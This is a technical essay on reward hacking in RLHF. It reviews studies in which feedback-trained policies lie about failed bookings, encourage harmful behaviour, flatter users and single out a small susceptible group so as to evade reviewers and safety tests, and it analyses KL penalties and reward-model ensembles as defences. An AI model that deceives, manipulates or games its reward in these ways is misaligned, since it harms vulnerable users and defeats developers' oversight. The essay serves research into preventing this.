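In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen if a policy trained on feedback from users it could influence, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the policy talked to them, received positive or negative ratings, and trained on the best and worst conversations. Training stopped when the ratings levelled off.

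The conversations lasted only one or two turns and came from four settings, with 128,000 different openings in total:

- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the policy highly for encouraging them. The policy learned to encourage them.
- Booking: a tool for buying tickets always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
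- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings if they did it and enjoyed it. The policy learned to leave out the risks.
- Politics: users liked agreement. The policy learned to endorse even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, behaved similarly, including one with 27 billion parameters.

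The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the rest would reward good advice. The background descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to tell the groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions differed in ways unrelated to gullibility.

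The reward favours this because a policy that treats the two groups differently can earn high ratings from both. Treating them differently also makes the harm hard to find. If one conversation in 50 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even at 75% of the training set. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at recognising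 this subtler behaviour.

The harmful policies often scored similarly to the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. The added safety data improved the test scores without fixing the behaviour, so it could have made a developer more confident in a harmful policy.

The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users would reward. They call the advice setting unrealistic. The study shows that ordinary training can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of susceptible users if one exists, but we can't infer from it how often real users give such feedback.

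The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from a live product that users' approval can favour sycophancy. However, OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, not one aimed at particular people, so the incident supports the broader concern about user feedback more than the specific finding about targeting.

### Do dissatisfied users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a policy more to exploit, since it can game any part of the system that collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. Each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report" because a programmer who needs working code will notice the problem, whereas a policy that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

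This argument is good when users can see a failure, dislike it and respond soon enough. Programmers often can, because bad code causes errors and they delete it. But a reaction helps only if it reaches the people or the reward that could correct the policy. A user who saw Composer issue a broken command may well have been annoyed, but the pipeline discarded that example. Cursor found the second exploit by monitoring the editing rate and doesn't say how it found the first, so its two published cases are weak evidence that users' complaints expose gaming.

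Users exposed the problem in the GPT-4o incident, and their public complaints led OpenAI to roll back the update within days. But those complaints reached OpenAI outside the reward system, while clicks and return rates had been better with the update. The average reaction can improve even when a minority of users strongly object.

Some harms appear too late to affect the reward. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw in that edit might stay hidden for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent and more informative, because the user will judge a finished result. Such feedback should reveal more failures, but only those the user can recognise at the time.

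Users can also rate harmful conversations positively. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier flagged conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of positive ratings than average.

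Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that a user had come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and, in many cases, said they regretted it. This pattern would be expected if users give low ratings for harms they recognise and miss the others. But it is only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and people who leave them may differ from those who don't.

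Even users who notice a problem may not report it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who felt manipulated by a chatbot's flattery stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks. If they leave no thumbs-down, their conversations disappear from the data while those of people who enjoy the flattery remain, so the next reward model would learn from users who are more favourable to flattery.

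The Claude study also tested whether a reward model with broader training would make the problem worse. It used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful responses. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that encouraged unhealthy reliance on the assistant. Broader training may therefore avoid amplifying what users wrongly reward, but it did not correct the problem in this test.

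Negative reactions are probably more informative than positive ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can follow a correct answer, a compliment or a friendly goodbye. But training on negative reactions can discourage honesty. In the booking experiment, the simulated customers tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted that the booking had failed, and the policy learned to stop admitting it.

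## Does a KL constraint stop over-optimisation?

The usual defence against a flawed reward model is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but does not correct them. It is meant to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### How the penalty changes the policy

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective. Training looks for the policy P that maximises:

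average score − β × KL(P‖Q)

Q is the reference policy, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reward model usually scores an answer once, at the end, while the software applies the penalty to each token. A token's penalty is β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy being trained and Q give it.

This problem has an exact solution. Let r(y) be the score of output y, and define a new policy P\*(y) = Q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals:

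β × ln Z − β × KL(P‖P\*)

The first term doesn't depend on P, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is P = P\*. P\* is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 2 points higher. At β = 1, the worse answer becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely as the better one, so the policy gives it 88% of the time. At β = 4, the policy gives it 62% of the time. The stronger penalty reduces the shift towards the worse answer, but no value of β would make the better answer more likely than the worse one.

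A strong penalty also blocks real improvements. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts. For the new policy to give it half the time, the answer's score must exceed the others by β × ln 999, or about 6.9β. At β = 4, that is a lead of 28 points. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the answer 95% of the time with a lead of only 3 points.

In practice, developers often use much weaker penalties. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried values of β between 0.03 and 0.1 with a fixed reference when training policies to summarise Reddit posts. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.2 points would lead the policy to pick the worse of the two answers 98% of the time if training reached the exact solution. Training often stops well before that,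 so the stopping point may matter as much as β.

### Fixed, reset and moving-average references

A live product needs a rule for when the reference changes, because limiting drift in each cycle does not limit total drift if the latest policy becomes the new reference every time. If the score stays the same, each cycle multiplies the probabilities by e^(score/β) again, so k cycles at β lead to the same policy as one cycle at β/k. In the example with two answers, four cycles at β = 4 raise the worse answer's share from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82% and finally 88%, the same share that a single cycle at β = 1 produces.

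A moving average changes the reference more gradually. The table assumes that the reference keeps 90% of its old weights after each cycle and takes 10% from the new policy. It also assumes that the policy has a single weight (the logarithm of the odds between the two answers) and that training reaches the exact solution every time. It shows how often the policy gives the worse answer at β = 4:

| Cycles | Fixed reference | Moving average | Reset every cycle |
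|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 62% | 66% | 88% |
| 10 | 62% | 72% | 99% |
| 31 | 62% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 71 | 62% | 98% | almost 100% |

After the first cycle, the moving average makes the drift ten times slower than resetting does, but the drift never stops. The equations in Zhang and Ba (2026), *EMA Policy Gradient*, imply something similar for larger models. If the reward keeps pushing in the same direction, the policy settles at a constant fraction of the speed it would have without a penalty:

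(1 − η) / (1 − η + s)

Here η is the share of its old weights that the reference keeps at each step, and s is the strength of the penalty's pull. With η = 0.99 and s = 0.04, the policy moves at a fifth of its unpenalised speed. If the reference is fixed, η = 1 and the speed falls to zero.

A KL penalty can also prevent a policy from improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs the penalty for leaving a fixed reference came to dominate the training objective, and updates shrank. The paper's method periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the policy so that learning can continue. Zhang and Ba found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of a set of olympiad problems with their method, compared with 50.8% for a standard algorithm. However, they also changed how the software computes the penalty. The rewards also came from checkable answers,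 so the result is evidence about learning rather than gaming.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical case for resets. With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the highest possible score. They proved that with such a weak penalty, basic policy-gradient training can make the best answers extremely rare even while the average score rises, and that recovering may take exponentially many steps. Resets allow a strong penalty in every cycle. If each cycle reaches its exact solution, then after t cycles the average score falls short of the maximum by at most:

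β × ln C / t

C is the average number of attempts the starting policy needs to produce a top-scoring answer. This theory assumes the score is correct. If an answer gets the top score because of a fault in the reward model, the same formula guarantees that the policy will eventually produce that answer.

The change can also be abrupt. Suppose the starting policy triggers a fault once in a million answers, and the faulty answer scores 5 points more than any other. With β = 1 and a reset after every cycle, the exact solution produces the fault in 0.015% of answers after one cycle, 2% after two and 77% after three. The second cycle moves the policy only 0.09 nats from the previous version. Real training could reinforce the fault only after sampling it, so the timing would be less predictable.

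Retraining the reward model between rounds changes the score but doesn't stop the policy from drifting away from the original model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with new preference data each time. Divergence from the original model accumulated when each round started from the previous round's policy.

### Does the penalty improve quality or only slow training?

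Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL penalty weights. A heavier penalty made the gold score level off earlier. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so the effect resembled stopping training early. The penalised policies got higher scores from the smaller reward model at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

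The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also includes an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The implicit penalty seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit one, and the researchers didn't know why.

If the penalty works like early stopping, it has the same weakness. Choosing β well requires knowing where true quality peaks, and finding that peak requires measuring true quality.

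More recent tests are mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against smaller judges that had been trained to imitate a 120-billion-parameter gold judge. With judges that scored answers without reasoning first, they tried KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and every policy still gamed the judge. But these penalties were weak for scores that ran from 0 to 9. Even at 0.1, if the judge overrates an answer by one point, the exact solution to the penalised objective makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to another. The experiment shows that penalties of this size can fail, but it doesn't test a strong one.

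Ackermann and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They trained small models on school maths problems, rewarding them either through a program that checked the final answer or through a small language model acting as judge. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on new problems:

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
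|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge supplied the reward and there was no KL penalty, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse. In the smaller version of this experiment, the policy learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. When the more reliable program supplied the reward, the penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. A KL penalty is therefore most useful when the reward is easy to game, and can do more harm than good when it isn't.

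As an alternative, Ackermann and colleagues propose a gradient penalty, which discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would greatly change the score. They reason that similar answers should have similar true quality, so a sharp peak in the score probably reflects an error. The penalty wouldn't catch an error that is equally large over a wide range of answers, such as a general preference for flattery. They acknowledge that the method could favour regions where the score is flat but wrong.

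Their results for resets are surprising. In theory, k resets at β are equivalent to a single run at β/k. In one comparison, the two reached similar reward-model scores, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. In the summarisation experiments, the best policy trained with resets beat human-written summaries more often than the best policy with a fixed reference did for three of the four models tested (for example, 78% against 62% for the smallest Pythia model). For the fourth model, the two policies were almost equal.

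The team's explanation is that training for many steps between resets lets the policy settle in flatter regions, where they found the reward model made fewer errors. This is good evidence that quality depends on how training reaches a solution, which the formula doesn't account for. But resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference in two of three later experiments on general instructions. The summarisation runs also lasted a limited number of steps, whereas the developer of a live product can keep resetting the reference indefinitely.

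### How a small divergence can hide a large change

Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes raise the divergence without affecting either score. Two simple cases show the difference:

- A policy used to open half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and now always uses "Sure". The divergence is 0.69 nats, and users lose nothing.
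- A dangerous answer used to appear once in a million times, and now appears 1% of the time. The divergence is 0.08 nats. In a product with a million conversations a day, the number of dangerous answers has risen from about one a day to 10,000.

Ten independent, harmless choices of wording like the first would add up to 6.9 nats. A strict limit might therefore stop a policy from adopting a consistent style while allowing it to produce the dangerous answer.

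Averaging over users can hide a change in the same way. If a policy misled only 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and the divergence was 5 nats for those users and zero for everyone else, the average would be only 0.1 nats. Checking the prompts with the largest divergence, as well as the average, would make such a change easier to find.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Asghari and colleagues penalise KL(Q‖P), with the reference policy first, the reverse of the usual order. If the updated policy raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to 50%, the usual divergence is 6.2 nats but the reverse is only 0.7. The reverse divergence mainly penalises a policy for dropping answers the reference gives, so it guards less strongly against unfamiliar outputs.

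### When a huge score costs almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. These policies produce very rare, extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often than the reference policy does.

Suppose the reference policy triggers a fault with score S with probability 1/S³. A new policy triggers it with probability 10/S, which adds about 10 points to the average score:

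| Score of the fault | Starting probability | New probability | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.002 |

The same gain requires less divergence when the fault is more extreme. At least 99% of answers are no better than before, so quality hardly changes while the score rises sharply. This doesn't work with a light tail. If the starting probability were e^(−S) instead, adding 10 points to the average would take about 10 nats of divergence, however extreme the fault.

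The reassuring result for score thresholds also holds for KL penalties. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality keeps growing as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because real errors depend on quality.

The theorem shows that these low-divergence policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues calculated the KL divergence needed to exploit the best string from their search of an open reward model. Using it in 1% of answers would require more than 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

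Limiting the range of the reward prevents this failure. Asghari and colleagues use a probability minus one half as the training signal, so no answer can receive a reward above one half, however high its raw score. But limits can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

### Would another measure of distance work better?

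Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose two changes to the penalty. The first replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × P(y)/Q(y) − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. Switching to "Sure" in every answer gives a chi-squared divergence of 1, and the dangerous answer gives 100. Chi-squared therefore ranks the dangerous answer as the larger change, which is more sensible than the order KL gives.

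The measure also comes with a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between score and quality on the reference policy's outputs, and measure both gains in standard deviations across those outputs. Then:

gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − c²) × χ²)) / c

Suppose c is 0.8 and training raises the score by 2 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 9, quality has risen by at least (2 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. If the divergence is 16, the bound is negative and quality may have fallen. A company could estimate c by asking people to judge a sample of the reference policy's outputs. But the bound applies only to the reference used to measure c, so the company would need a new estimate after every reset.

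The second change matters for tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in occupancy, meaning how often the policy reaches each situation, rather than in the choices it makes there. In one simulation, a policy that gave insulin to diabetic patients was scored with too much weight on keeping costs down. A policy could stay close to the reference at every decision by giving slightly less insulin each time, but over many decisions the patients' glucose levels would move far outside the healthy range.

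In that simulation, the usual KL penalty on choices did not improve on the reference policy, which had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Penalising occupancy raised the true reward to −48.9 with KL divergence and −47.6 with chi-squared, so most of the benefit came from comparing the situations the policies reached rather than their choices. Training directly on the true reward reached −43.4.

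For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the choice of divergence could make a difference. The true reward, measured by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 for the starting policy to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best setting for each penalty, it was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. This difference is small compared with the variation between KL runs, so chi-squared is at best slightly better here. Occupancy might matter much more for a coding agent that runs programs and talks to a user over many turns, because that case is more like the insulin example.

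Another proposal, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures how far the outputs move within the reward model's internal representation, which is meant to give the policy more freedom than a token-by-token KL penalty. However, differences that the representation misses would go unpenalised, and these could include flaws that the reward model fails to detect.

### Spending the divergence budget

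The constraint is more useful while people are correcting the score. Suppose the first reward model overrates the worse of the two answers by 2 points, and retrained models then correctly score it 1 point below the better one. At β = 4, with a reset after every cycle, the worse answer's share rises from 50% to 62%, then falls to 56%, 50% and 44%. At β = 1, it would have reached 88% before the correction began. With the stronger penalty, users see fewer bad answers in the meantime, but the policy learns more slowly from the corrected score.

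With a fixed reference, the exact solution depends only on the latest score, so the worse answer's share would fall from 62% to 44% in a single cycle. Resets build the old error into the new reference, so later scores have to outweigh that error. A company that resets its reference soon after a bad update therefore makes the mistake harder to undo.

A team can train with a moving reference and still measure total divergence from a fixed one, such as the last version for which people judged a large number of outputs. When the total reaches a limit, the team pauses updates until it has enough new comparisons to justify raising the limit.

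In the earlier invented example, each five-hourly update adds 0.1 to the square root of the divergence, so a limit of 10 nats would allow about 32 updates, or a little under a week. A penalty that halved this increase would extend the time to nearly two weeks. The extra week helps only if people use it to judge the new outputs and correct the reward model.

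## Do several reward models resist gaming better than one?

A KL penalty discourages every large departure from the reference policy, including the useful ones. An ensemble of reward models is a more selective defence. The company trains several reward models for the same job, varying the random seed or starting model. Training on human comparisons pushes the models towards similar scores on familiar outputs. Their scores for unfamiliar outputs are guesses, and the company can lower the reward when those guesses differ.

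### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning k scores into one reward:

- Mean: (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ sets how much disagreement costs

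Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 5, 4, −1 | 2.7 | −1 | −0.8 |
| B, if all three models share an error | 5, 4, 4 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 |

With the scores in the second row, the mean selects B, while the minimum and the variance penalty select A. If B is a bad answer that two of the models overrate, the third model's low score is enough for those two rules to reject it. In the last row, the third model also overrates B, so every rule selects B.

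The minimum score is meaningful only if the reward models share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't guarantee. If the third model's scores were 4 points higher for both answers, A would score 2, 2, 6 and B would score 5, 4, 3. Choosing the answer with the higher minimum would now favour B, although each model's ranking would be unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

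Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are versions of one formula:

reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. For answer B, with scores of 5, 4 and −1, the formula gives 2.3 at β = 10, 0.1 at β = 1 and −0.5 at β = 0.5. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula, and matches it exactly if the possible scores follow a normal distribution. When the scores are widely scattered and β is small, the approximation is too low. At β = 0.5 it gives B a reward of −4.2, well below the lowest of its three scores.

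Hahami and colleagues suggest setting this β equal to the weight of the KL penalty to avoid tuning λ. That default looks doubtful in practice, because the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used would imply a λ of 50, but they report good results with λ at 0.1. A small ensemble also measures disagreement poorly. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, and reducing it to 20% would take 51 models.

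### The founding experiments

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters), trained on the same data with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

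The main best-of-n tests used the 44-million-parameter models and up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The gold score never fell as the number of answers grew when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

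Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a KL penalty of 0.2, twenty times as strong, which also reduced quality considerably. This is the best argument for ensembles, which let the policy move further before the score becomes unreliable.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third was writing summaries that stay faithful to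 a news article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, on both the summary and assistant tasks. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on high scores for answers that the other models scored lower. An ensemble of models that differ only in fine-tuning can therefore miss errors that come from pretraining.

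The researchers compared both kinds of ensemble, each with five members, with single reward models. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n sampling with the largest models produced these win rates against the original policy:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen this data also preferred the ensembles' choices, but it detected more over-optimisation in the reinforcement learning runs than the larger reward model did.

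The gains didn't depend much on how cautiously the reward models' scores were combined. Taking the mean score was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. This conflicts with the noisy-label results of Coste and colleagues, so a company can't assume the most pessimistic rule is the safest.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific kinds of gaming in policies trained on ensembles with different pretraining:

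- Assistant answers: the share written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%, although people had chosen and rejected lists about equally often.
- Reddit summaries: length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post.
- News summaries: training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong.

The ensembles didn't prevent any of this because all five members gave higher scores to the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where every model can extend the same mistaken pattern.

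The source of the labels may explain why Coste and colleagues found better results. They added noise by flipping labels at random, which gives reward models no consistent bias to learn. They also used the gold model's scores as the measure of quality, so if it and the smaller models all gave higher scores to lists, using more lists would have counted as an improvement.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a general version of this limit. Each reward model's error has a part shared with the others and a part of its own. Averaging n independently trained models shrinks the individual part in proportion to 1/√n, so four models halve it and 100 reduce it to a tenth. The shared part stays the same however many models are averaged. If the shared error is zero, the policy trained on the average approaches the one the true reward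 would produce as n grows. Otherwise, it approaches a policy trained on a reward that still contains the shared error.

The proof explains which errors an ensemble can remove, but it is little help in choosing how many models to use. Its upper bound on the remaining loss includes a factor that can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With R = 5 and β = 0.5, that factor is about a billion. A company would therefore still need experiments to choose the ensemble's size. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, four or five models were usually enough.

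### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times the computing and memory of running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, a Google DeepMind study, reduced this to the cost of one by averaging the models' weights:

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Here φ₁ to φ_M are the weights of M separately fine-tuned reward models. Averaging these weights works because all the models start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough to combine. Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks would normally produce nonsense.

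The team tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a large language model in place of human judges. The policy trained with an average of six reward models beat the policy trained with the best single one 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten delayed over-optimisation further but didn't raise peak quality, perhaps because the extra four models were less accurate. The judge was the same model that had labelled the training data, so the test measures how well the summaries matched that model's preferences rather than people's.

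Weight averaging seems especially robust to labelling errors. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong ones than an ordinary ensemble did. In a simplified mathematical model, a feature learned in a fraction p of the runs has weight p in the ensemble and p² in the averaged model. A quirk learned in 10% of runs would therefore have a weight of 10% in the ensemble but only 1% in the averaged model.

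A bias that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues expect that if every model relies on summary length, the averaged model will too. Weight averaging also rules out combining models with different pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in the Google experiments. And because it produces only one score, it gives no measure of disagreement between the models.

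*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a compromise that keeps the separate scores. Three small output layers share a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so most of the computation happens only once. Over-optimisation was milder than with an ordinary reward model, but because the output layers share a network, they probably share many of its errors.

### Training reward models on attacks

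A company can also use an ensemble to find weaknesses in its reward model and repair them. Bukharin and colleagues did this with their attacking policy, which exploits disagreement between two reward models. They kept answers with an unusually large gap in scores, paired each with an ordinary answer, and labelled the ordinary one as better without asking a person. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and retrained the reward model from scratch.

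After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. When the initial reward model was trained on human comparisons, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the repaired model as with the original. In a test with a gold reward model, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that quality held up for longer. This is useful in a live product, where nobody knows exactly when to stop training.

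Adding far more than 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. A company could more easily afford this when refitting its reward model than at every policy update. The attack also depends on a second reward model giving the bad answer a low score, so it misses errors both models share.

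### What caution costs

With a five-member ensemble, a company that scores a million answers per update needs five million scores. Scoring an answer takes less computing than writing one, so the total computing for the update rises less than fivefold, but the extra scoring recurs with every update. Pretraining each member separately takes far more computing. Starting from existing models made by different developers might provide similar variety with less computing, though these experiments didn't test that.

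*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as too computationally demanding for training on fresh outputs. It proposes a single reward model that estimates a range for each score, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the right value. Such guarantees normally require new outputs to resemble those used to set the range. A policy that keeps changing breaks that condition, so the range would need regular checks against new human judgements.

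Caution can also block improvements, because a new and better kind of answer is unfamiliar too. Suppose such an answer has a true quality of 4, and three reward models score it 6, 4 and 2, while all three give a familiar answer 3. The new answer's mean score is 4, so averaging favours it. Its reward falls to 2 under the minimum and to 2.7 under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, so both cautious rules would train the policy to keep giving the familiar answer.

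Using the lowest score in an ensemble gives a more pessimistic estimate as the ensemble grows. If the models' errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 too low. Adding models to make the estimate more reliable therefore also penalises unfamiliar answers more heavily.

Bukharin and colleagues found another reason not to penalise all disagreement. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary outputs (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the attacking policy's outputs (−0.70). Small disagreements are therefore mostly noise, and penalising only the unusually large ones may work better. However, the attacking policy was trained to produce disagreement, so the correlation could be weaker for outputs that ordinary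 training produces.

The strongest recent figure comes from outside language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduced gaming by up to 93.6% in simple decision tasks and simulated robot control by discounting rewards when the system's value estimates or its human annotators disagreed. Those tasks have far fewer possible outputs than a chatbot does, so this is weak evidence that a live assistant would benefit as much.

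*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that caution before release can increase gaming afterwards. In its experiments, caution meant holding the policy closer to its reference during offline training, rather than penalising disagreement between reward models. The argument still matters for a deployed model, because a policy that starts close to its reference can produce unfamiliar outputs once live updates begin.

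### Penalty, alarm or guide

A company can track how much the reward models disagree about each new version's outputs and treat high disagreement as a warning, whether or not it also puts disagreement into the reward. Coste and colleagues found that the variance between reward models almost tripled when they trained a policy on the mean score. Meta's comparison of two win rates may have worked like this, if the team did use two reward models.

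Using the extra reward models as an alarm takes less compute than using them as a penalty, because they need to score only a sample of outputs. Suppose a company sets a threshold that 2.5% of the reference policy's outputs exceed. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from a new version, about 250 should exceed it by chance, give or take 30. A count of 400 would be a good reason to delay the release and have people read those outputs.

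Disagreement between reward models is a weaker warning of gaming when the same models are also used to train the policy. When Coste and colleagues trained with a variance penalty on noisy labels, disagreement rose by only about 20%, compared with 150% when they used the mean. Some of that difference reflects better outputs, but the penalty also rewards a policy for moving towards errors that all the models share. Disagreement would then stay low while quality fell. A reward model that isn't used to train the policy gives a more independent warning, especially if it was pretrained differently.

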